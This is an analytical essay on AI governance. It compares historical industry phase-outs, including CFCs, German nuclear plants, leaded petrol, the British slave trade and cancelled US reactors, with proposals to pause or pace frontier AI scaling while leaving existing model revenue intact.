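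Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's CFC business in the 1980s as only marginally profitable, and it brought in about 2 per cent of the company's profits. CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007) calls CFCs a cash cow for DuPont, which may have been true earlier.

DuPont had found possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. It expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, with higher profit margins because fewer companies could make them. A company that switched alone would have lost its customers to rivals still selling CFCs, but a ban would create a market for substitutes.

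In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came to expect strict American rules, and in 1986 it announced support for international limits, though it still opposed rules that would bind only American companies. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

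In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half by 2000. The next March, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and a fund to help developing countries. The United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Congress also taxed some of the extra profit producers could make while CFCs were scarce. The substitutes eventually earned DuPont more than CFCs had, according to CNN Money.

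### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germany closed nuclear power stations that were still selling electricity. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder began a phase-out in 2002 after negotiating with the owners, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. His successor, Angela Merkel, announced in 2010 that she would reverse it, then dropped that plan after the Fukushima accident in 2011. That year parliament voted by a large majority for a faster phase-out, with the last reactor due to close at the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, and other power stations and imports replaced their output.

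The owners of Germany's nuclear plants sued over the phase-out. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but told the government to pay partial compensation. In 2021 the two sides settled on about €2.428 billion, according to the German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Clean Energy Wire explains that about €2.3 billion of this was for electricity that two of the companies could no longer generate in their own plants, and the rest was for investments made on the expectation that plants would run longer.

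Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, received €1.425 billion, about 30 per cent of the nearly €4.7 billion it had reportedly claimed in international arbitration, according to Greentech Media. The size of the claim suggests that Vattenfall expected its reactors to earn much more than this, though a company in a lawsuit has reason to claim a large sum.

### Leaded petrol

Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. By the mid-1950s leaded petrol dominated the American market, and Multinational Monitor (1990) reports that DuPont fought relentlessly to defend it, even helping to introduce a car engine that ran only on leaded petrol.

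The US government began restricting lead in petrol in the 1970s. Lead damages catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from the 1975 model year, so those cars needed unleaded petrol. Owners of older cars could still buy leaded petrol for years, and the United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. Refiners replaced the lead with other additives and more processing. Manufacturers of lead additives could keep selling them abroad, and Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so only in 2021.

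### The British slave trade

British merchants shipped enslaved Africans to the Caribbean, where planters forced them to grow sugar. A mass campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Historians disagree about whether the sugar economy that depended on the trade was thriving or declining at the time.

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution and that overproduction led to abolition. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) with statistics on British overseas trade. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he showed that trade with the British West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after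 Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. Britain had also won enough territory and naval power to come close to monopolising the slave trade.

Ryden (2003) defends the idea of decline in *Does Decline Make Sense?* He argues that earlier historians relied on London sugar prices, which had risen partly because of wartime shipping costs and inflation. Adjusted for inflation, sugar prices in Jamaica fell over the eighteenth century, and fell especially sharply after a brief rise during the Haitian Revolution.

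sehepunkte's *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition, 1783-1807* (2009), a review of Ryden's later book, describes how a further fall in prices in 1806 led planters to ask for subsidies. Lord Grenville then argued in the House of Lords that planters were buying too many slaves and producing too much sugar. The review finds Ryden's case plausible but notes that economic arguments played little part in the House of Commons.

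Drescher and Ryden could both be largely right, because planters can export more sugar while earning less on each barrel. For the merchants, *Benefitting from brutality?* (Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that British, French and Dutch slave voyages between 1750 and 1795 returned an average of 11 to 14 per cent over several years, less than other investments. But results varied widely, and *Market Structure and the Profits of the British African Trade* finds that the best British firms earned more than 50 per cent.

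Abolishing the slave trade was costly for British planters. In most Caribbean colonies, more enslaved people died than were born, so planters relied on new captives to maintain their workforce. Between 1807 and 1834, the enslaved population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Planters in Cuba and Brazil, who could still import captives, gained from the decline. When Parliament abolished slavery in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

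| Activity | Profitability | Who ended it | Time taken | Substitute | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low by the 1980s | Governments, by treaty | 21 years in the US | More expensive chemicals | Fund for developing countries |
| German reactors | High enough for owners to sue | Parliament | 21 years | Other power stations | €2.4 billion to owners |
| Leaded petrol | Dominant product in the 1950s | National governments | Over 20 years in the US | Unleaded petrol | None in the US |
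| British slave trade | Disputed | Parliament | 20 years | Labour of people already enslaved | £20 million to slaveholders, in the 1830s |

### American reactors after the 1970s

American utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s. From 1978 they ordered none for decades, and they cancelled more than 100 of their earlier orders. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no new construction began between 1977 and 2013. But existing reactors kept running. At the end of 1988, 110 had operating licences, and they supplied about 20 per cent of the country's electricity that year, according to GAO's *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989).

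The cancellation of planned US nuclear reactors resembles a halt to frontier AI scaling that leaves deployment alone, since existing reactors kept running. The cause was different, though, because in most cases the utilities themselves decided to stop. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982, and many utilities gave more than one.

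| Reason | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| State refused permission | 6 |

Utilities never gave regulation as their only reason for cancelling reactors, but it made reactors slower and more expensive to build. The number of official guides on meeting the licensing rules rose from 11 in 1970 to about 370 in 1989. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 hardened public opposition, but new orders had stopped by then. Weak demand for electricity also affected coal and oil plants, and GAO found that utilities cancelled about 90 of them over the same period.

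In the terms used for AI companies, the next reactor was no longer self-funding, even though existing reactors still earned money.

The utilities that owned the reactors put up little resistance. Most utilities' shares had fallen well below their book value, which is the company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. Selling new shares to pay for a reactor would have hurt existing shareholders, so managers had good reason to build less. When a utility cancelled a reactor, state regulators usually let it pass most of the cost on to customers and taxpayers. Executives told GAO that they wanted simpler licensing, standard designs and more research, but no utility was seriously considering another reactor.

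The companies that built reactors had more to lose, but they could still earn money from the existing ones. Herman Hill, a General Electric executive, told Thomas (*New Opportunities for Power Systems*, 1982) that about 100 reactors built by the company or its licensees would be running in the 1990s, and called them an important market for refuelling and servicing. But these services could not keep every factory open. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, part of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimates that closures and mergers had already cut US capacity to supply reactors by two thirds. A long halt to frontier scaling might similarly scatter the people and equipment needed to restart it.

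These reactors are good evidence that a company can survive on its existing products without expanding, but weaker evidence that outsiders can stop a company that wants to expand. Utilities were also better protected from competition than AI companies are. Most had a local monopoly, and a reactor does not lose its customers when someone builds a better one elsewhere. An AI company that stopped development while its rivals continued could lose much of its income within a year or two.

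### Who resists a halt

Suppose a ban would cost one company $5 billion but benefit 300 million people by $20 each, or $6 billion in total. The company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the ban, but few people would write even one letter supporting it to gain $20.

The slave trade had concentrated interests of this kind. Gresham College reports that ships from Liverpool made 80 per cent of British slaving voyages in the last decade or so before abolition. Wealthy Jamaican planters in London ran a lobbying group. The government also had money at stake, since duties on Caribbean trade at times funded 40 per cent of spending in William Pitt's wartime budgets, according to the sehepunkte review. Campaigners against the trade organised enough ordinary people to make the issue hard to ignore. Drescher estimates that two thirds of the eligible men in Manchester signed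 the town's first petition in 1787.

Users also defend products they already depend on. When DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs, its customers worried about servicing billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment. They had less reason to worry about the price of substitutes, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's substitute.

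A good substitute can also divide producers. Maxwell and Briscoe describe an alliance of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists and companies with promising new chemicals both wanted limits on CFCs. Smaller producers that could not make the new chemicals lost out. A halt to frontier scaling could divide AI companies too, because a company with popular existing models would have less to lose than one still trying to catch up.

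Governments can use payments to win consent before a halt or to settle disputes afterwards. Developing countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and their use of CFCs was growing, so they had reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's fund helped persuade them to join. Germany's payments to nuclear plant operators ended lawsuits over a phase-out that parliament had already approved.

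### Ending growth or withdrawing a product

A halt to frontier scaling may meet less resistance than a ban on existing AI models, because people know what they would lose if a model they use every day disappeared but do not yet depend on a better one.

Several governments began by restricting growth and left existing uses alone. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until problems including waste disposal were resolved, but it exempted plants already under construction. American regulators required unleaded petrol in new cars long before they banned leaded petrol for old ones. Parliament ended the British slave trade 27 years before slavery began to end in Britain's colonies, leaving hundreds of thousands of people enslaved. DuPont also began by supporting a cap on CFC production at existing levels.

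These cases show that governments often stop new construction or trade before ending existing operations, but not that this order greatly reduces resistance. Comparing the United States with Germany doesn't show that either. American utilities accepted the end of new reactor orders because they no longer wanted new reactors, while German utilities sued over closures because they wanted to keep running theirs. Ending the slave trade alone took 20 years, partly because planters needed it to keep their existing plantations going.

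Ending an industry's growth also harms the people whose jobs depend on that growth. In the early 1980s, about half of the American nuclear industry's 90,000 workers designed or made reactors and other nuclear equipment, and the other half ran existing plants.

AI investors would probably resist a halt much more than the shareholders of American utilities did. Anthropic's investors are paying for growth, so a halt could cut the company's May 2026 valuation by more than half even if it kept all its customers.

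### How far these cases apply to AI

Laws are one of the main ways outsiders stop companies, so the need for laws or treaties in these cases is not a good defense of Premise 5. It does suggest that companies alone are unlikely to bring about a halt. Someone who believes AI development is unstoppable could still object that these halts were slow.

A more serious objection is that these halts took a long time. AI companies release new models every few months, so a campaign that took 20 years could easily succeed too late. But much of the time in these cases was spent replacing equipment and finding substitutes, which would be unnecessary if existing models stayed available. Governments and companies can also decide quickly after a shock. Germany voted for its faster nuclear phase-out in the same year as the Fukushima accident, and DuPont decided to stop making CFCs within a week of the ozone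 report, though years of argument had made both decisions easier. A government that wanted to halt AI quickly would need a workable plan ready before such a shock.

The biggest difference from frontier AI is that none of these governments expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage by carrying on. A country that secretly made CFCs would have gained cheaper refrigerators, and French reactors posed little military threat to Germany. Britain gave up an economic advantage by abolishing its slave trade while it was at war, but it had the strongest navy in the world. It spent about £12 million between 1816 and 1865 trying to suppress other countries' slave trades. Ships still carried about 2.25 million enslaved Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860. The historian David Eltis estimates that British pressure prevented the shipment of only about 290,000 others.

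This difference matters most between the United States and China. If either expects AI to decide a future war, it has a much stronger reason to cheat on an agreement than any country had to keep making CFCs. If AI instead brings mainly commercial gains that several countries can share, governments would face a problem closer to the one at Montreal, where DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour its European competitors.

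Like CFCs, AI has only a few leading producers, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate. But CFC makers reported their production through a system DuPont had helped set up, while AI companies keep much of their research secret. A government that feared falling behind would therefore want much stronger proof that its rivals had stopped.

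## Ways to separate product revenue from frontier scaling

American utilities accepted the end of new reactor orders partly because their existing reactors kept earning money. To put AI developers in a similar position, separating product revenue from frontier scaling has to reduce the profit from building a stronger model without cutting the income from existing ones.

The quantity to shrink is N − M, where, as in the earlier examples, N is the income a company would have if its next model succeeded and M is the income its existing products would earn anyway. Taking a fixed sum out of M would make the company poorer without shrinking this difference, because it would lose that money whether or not it built the next model.

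A rule that binds every developer can reduce N − M when competition has made it large. In the earlier example, building a new product was worth 2 to a company whose rival was about to make its old product worthless. If a rule stops the rival too, building is worth −4, so the company gains nothing by breaking the rule. But if the new product would also win the rival's customers, it would add 24, and building would still be worth 2 even under the rule. The government could then fine anyone who builds, or it could take a sixth of the extra 24. Taking a sixth would leave 20 and reduce the gain to zero.

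### Limits on training and research

The first widely known proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, in a 2023 open letter. According to Gan's summary, the institute asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Companies could still have sold GPT-4 and weaker models, and trained new ones up to that level. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a six-month delay reduces the present value of a new model's income by only about 5 per cent, so the pause would mainly have delayed the reward for frontier scaling, with little reduction in its value.

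In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed another open letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for American law. The simplest is a pause, enforced by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers. They could sell as much use of their existing models as they liked, but would have to leave any spare chips idle. Engineers could still make those models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

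Another of its options restricts the tools researchers use rather than training. Companies could sell a new model as soon as it was ready, but they could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would make the next stage of development slower and more expensive, but companies would still earn the full income from a stronger model.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would require the company to keep it below a limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could sell any model, old or new, as long as it stayed under the ceiling. But it might have to withdraw an existing model that turned out to be dangerous, so the system would not fully protect current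 income. The group admits that 1 per cent a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling would also depend on the assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models of that scale.

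People could keep using existing AI under the agreement, including models trained above the new limit. Inspectors would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and might last for decades. Its designers accept that it would impose costs on the industry and financial markets, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

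Anthropic's chief executive wants something much milder. In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- *Risk assessment:* companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
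- *Testing and auditing:* government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- *Embedded evaluators:* outside assessors would get roughly the same access as employees.
- *A speed limit:* companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
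- *Pacing the frontier:* progress in capabilities would have to leave time for safety and security to keep up.

The speed limit is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It restricts only research, so a company could sell the new model from the first day unless the government had blocked it. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, under the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

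Anthropic has begun to apply the speed limit to itself, with a 14-day wait. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that its current models stay on sale. A third step affects revenue more directly. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which has delayed some launches.

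Lifland's group estimated how far each of these steps would push back two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates this delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, so the waits would total 84 days.

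OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on a limit to how well a pretrained model may predict unseen text, and not go beyond it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. They could sell any model within the limit and keep improving it with other kinds of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help but prefer other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

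| Proposal | What it restricts | What developers could sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training above GPT-4's level for six months or more | GPT-4 and anything weaker |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | All frontier training and research that needs compute | Existing models |
| Nine-month rule | Newer models' use in AI research | Existing and new models |
| Risk ceiling | Anything that takes a company over the limit | Models that keep it under the limit |
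| International agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Existing models and smaller new ones |
| Amodei's speed limit | New models' use in AI research for 60 to 90 days | Existing and new models, unless the government blocks them |
| Pachocki's limit | Pretraining beyond an agreed measure | Existing models and new ones within the limit |

Only the pause and the international agreement remove the income from a stronger model, and they do so only while they last. The nine-month rule and Amodei's speed limit mostly delay that income.

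### Rules on how companies divide their compute

A government could also let capability research continue with fewer chips. Another option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for building stronger models. Paying customers used at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, so the 70 per cent minimum would more than double their share unless free users took much of the rest of that 70 per cent.

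Companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety work, so the AI Futures Project would require them to publish their safety results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start by reserving about 5 per cent of compute for safety, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. It would also forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because their sales could otherwise contribute directly to the next model.

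Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would set a maximum for capability research instead of a minimum for everything else. Companies would regularly publish a breakdown of their compute, which an independent auditor would check. This is their example of how a cap of about 20 per cent might change a company's allocation, with figures rounded:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
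|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

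Limits on compute shares delay a stronger model but still let the company profit from it. They also raise income from existing models, as long as customers will pay for the extra capacity. If every company faces the same limit, customers also stay with each company's existing models for longer.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. The AI lab in the model starts with 50 per cent of its chips assigned to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. At full speed, the lab reaches its goal in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's model of racing labs.

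The regulator tries to minimise that chance within two limits. A *service budget* caps customers' losses, in the main case at 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A deadline prevents any new capability from arriving more than 12 months late, to reduce the risk that a rival overtakes the lab.

If the compute comes from serving customers, they get less service now, but better models arrive on the original dates. If it comes from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available once capability research has reached its goal.

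The cheaper choice depends on how many of those research chips can serve customers afterwards. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it. Customers who lose 11.5 per cent of their services therefore keep about 35 per cent of the compute, because 45 × 0.885² is about 35. When capability research ends, their services jump by an amount that depends on their new share:

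| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Jump in services | Cheaper source of extra safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (no research chips can serve customers) | 13% | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 34% | Both cost the same |
| 95% (all research chips can serve customers) | 64% | Customers |

When the jump is large, customers lose a lot with each month of delay, so it is better to take compute from them at the start and finish on time. They lose little from delay if the jump is small, and compute should then come from capability research as well. The better choice changes at a customer share of 63.5 per cent.

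That threshold moves when a lab spends more of its compute on research. In the model, research speed also rises with the square root of compute, so taking five percentage points from a research share of 50 per cent slows progress by about 5 per cent, while taking them from a share of 73 per cent slows it by only 3.5 per cent. If the research share is above 64 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip it released. Gan argues that Anthropic is in this position because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending did not serve paying customers. But that figure includes free users and safety research, so the share for capability research could be below 64 per cent.

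The same uncertainty about chips affects a pause that allows companies only to serve customers, because any research chips badly suited to that work would sit idle.

### Sharing the prize or the findings

In Tan's model, countries race to deploy AGI because the winner takes nearly everything, so Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the earlier example, where the prize is 100 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, the first country to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 100. If the winner had to give the other country about 44 per cent of the prize, each would expect to lose 65 whichever of them deployed. Neither would gain by going first, and both would do better if nobody deployed.

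Companies could make a similar promise through a *windfall clause*, a commitment to give away part of any profits above a very high level. Such a clause would not affect today's sales or the ordinary profit on the next model. In the three-stage programme with a prize of 50 and a product worth 12, starting stage 2 was worth 3.5. If a windfall clause took half the prize, that value would fall to −2.75 and the backers would stop. If the product were worth 24, stage 2 would be worth starting even without the prize, so the clause could not stop it. Windfall clauses are therefore better suited to a company that is betting on AGI than to one whose next model will sell well anyway.

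Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay for the damage. In the model, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out and so doesn't affect a country's choice to go first, but a liability payment would make it count. Tan finds that the payment must equal the two countries' combined loss, or twice the loss to one. In the example, the payment is 1,000, and a country would go first only for a prize above 262.5, compared with 12.5 without liability. At 262.5, the expected prize just covers the cost of deployment and both countries' expected losses.

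Tan concedes that nobody could collect this money after a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation. He argues that the threat of having to pay would still deter developers, because the same failures can also cause smaller disasters and a developer cannot tell beforehand which kind it is risking. But no court can make the United States or China pay such a sum, and a company can pay only up to what it owns, so a company that risks far more damage than that ignores part of the danger.

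Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new federal law. Under that standard, a careful company whose model caused a disaster might owe nothing, whereas Tan's payment depends on the damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that governments should keep liability but cannot rely on it alone.

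Developers could also share what they discover. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs under an ideal form of open source, in which each lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab can get ahead, so none can improve its chance of winning the commercial prize by hurrying. Each lab's research also advances the other labs' models, so each lab bears all the danger its work adds instead of a third of it. In the model, the labs slow down to the pace a common rule would set and take 69 months instead of 18.

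Publication shrinks N − M because competitors can soon offer an equally good model, which leaves the company that paid for the research with little extra profit. A company that has to publish only its research findings can still earn money by selling access to its current models. If it also had to release their weights, other companies could run the same models and undercut its prices.

Labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The AI Futures Project supports complete openness about AI research as part of an international agreement, but thinks it makes much less sense for the United States to do this alone. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from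 American models and methods. Publishing everything would give away much of that lead, though the group says the loss would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway.

### Moving frontier research to a public body

Governments could take over frontier scaling and leave companies to sell the results. Allied countries could, for example, form a partnership modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory funded jointly by its member states. The partnership would build new models in stages, and its members would vote on whether to fund each stage. Companies could keep selling their existing models and license any new ones the partnership decided to release. If every company could get the same licence, a stronger model would give none of them an advantage over the others.

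This design moves the decision to a funder that has to find new money each time. In the three-stage programme, backers without product income stopped after bad news that did not stop those with a product to sell. A public laboratory would be as easy to stop as a programme without income only if it could not keep the licence fees, because with them it might eventually be able to pay for the next stage without asking anyone. Member governments might still consider the fees when they voted, but they would also have reason to consider the danger to their citizens, which a company can leave out of its accounts.

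The votes would involve very large sums. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on research at a rate of about $43 billion a year, nearly four times the total cost Congress expected when it cancelled the Super Collider. Sums that large would give members good reason to examine each stage closely, but contractors and local politicians could come to depend on the laboratory, as they did on the Clinch River reactor. Britain stayed in the Concorde project largely because it had no way out, so the founding treaty would also need to let members withdraw, or let funding lapse unless they renewed it.

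The plan would work only if companies gave up frontier scaling. Otherwise, a public laboratory would add another competitor to the race, and in Gan's racing model, going from three labs to four or five raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent. A partnership limited to allies would also leave out China.

The proposal for an international agreement considers a joint global project as an alternative, but favors preventing superintelligence altogether for now. It argues that nobody, including governments and international bodies, yet knows how to give advanced AI human values. A public laboratory could stop more easily than a company, but if it continued, it could build the same dangerous system.

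### An accord that leaves speed free

The most prominent agreement between AI companies and the US government uses none of these methods. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of safeguards and accepted that Congress might later make them law. The accord sets no penalties, and its supporters call it "morally binding".

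The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company that signed it keeps its income from existing models and gains as much as before from a stronger model, so N − M does not change.

Audits could still make development safer by leading companies to put more effort into safety. In Gan's racing model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent if every lab has to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety research but can otherwise race. It falls to about 4 per cent if the labs also coordinate how much they spend on capability research.

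## Whether separation would make a halt possible

A voluntary agreement that doesn't limit the speed of development doesn't reduce what a company gains from a stronger model. A binding rule can reduce that gain, but the effect depends on who is bound by it. In the running example, a developer earns 12 from its old product. The next stage of development costs 10 and has a 50% chance of producing a replacement that earns 24. A rival is about to launch a product that will take all the old product's customers.

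| Situation | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|
| No rule, and the developer builds | 2 |
| A rule stops this developer but not its rival | 0 |
| A rule stops both, and both obey | 12 |
| A rule stops both, but this developer builds anyway | 8 |

A developer loses the 12 to its rival if the rule binds it alone. Under a rule that binds everyone, it keeps the 12, and the next stage is again worth ½ × 12 − 10 = −4, so stopping is more profitable. The developer also does better than it would in the race, which gives it a reason to support the rule. The last row assumes that the new product would replace only the developer's own product. If the new product would also win the rival's customers, the rule would need a fine as well.

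There are at least five reasons to doubt that this would work outside an example.

### Where selling ends and scaling begins

Companies keep improving their models after the first large training run. They train the models further on particular tasks (post-training) and let them compute for longer before answering. A developer under a halt could describe each improvement as maintenance and still end up with a much stronger model.

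Anthropic's training delay in late 2026 raised this suspicion because it covered only pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway.

Inspectors could detect some of this. Gan cites Heim and colleagues (2024), who found that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. Inspectors could use that to detect post-training, but not longer computation when a model answers, since that is part of serving customers. But longer computation makes every answer more expensive, so a company can improve its product this way only as far as its chips and its customers' budgets allow.

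Safety research is hard to tell from capability research because the same experiment can serve both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares what a regulator would have to observe under different rules. If all compute must serve customers, inspectors need to check only that nobody is training or improving a model. If companies may use the compute freed by a halt for safety research, inspectors also have to judge whether the work is safety research. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it also stops dedicated safety research.

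A loose line would not necessarily give companies more reason to break the rule. Suppose permitted improvements raise the old product's income from 12 to 18. A forbidden new model that earns 24 then adds only 6 instead of 12, and the next stage is worth −7 instead of −4. But models would become more capable during the halt, so the public would get less safety from it.

### Rivals abroad and open-weight models

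A national rule does not bind foreign developers. They could catch up with the halted companies' models and take their customers, and anyone can keep running open-weight models that are already public. In the example, stopping still pays as long as the old product keeps at least a third of its income, so a lot depends on how quickly others catch up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, but it fades as the gap closes. If both speeds stay constant, the follower catches up with a halted leader in

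T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, in which research speeds up, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Gan set these numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead and of China's catch-up time. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but is not evidence that it would.

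A government could try to lengthen this period. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by guarding research secrets better, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months.

Gan also estimates the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for that long. The leader cannot pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause of 24 months would reduce the chance to 7 per cent.

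These figures hold only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the other country finishes developing its own AI instead, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent. One country may be able to halt alone for about a year, but a lasting halt has to include its rivals.

### Buyers who stop waiting for better models

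A halt might also increase sales of existing models by giving businesses less reason to wait for better ones. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business that can build AI into its systems now, run a small trial first, or wait. If it builds now, it pays a cost it cannot recover and captures only part of the improvement in later models. Faster expected progress can therefore make a business delay a full commitment even though AI is becoming more useful.

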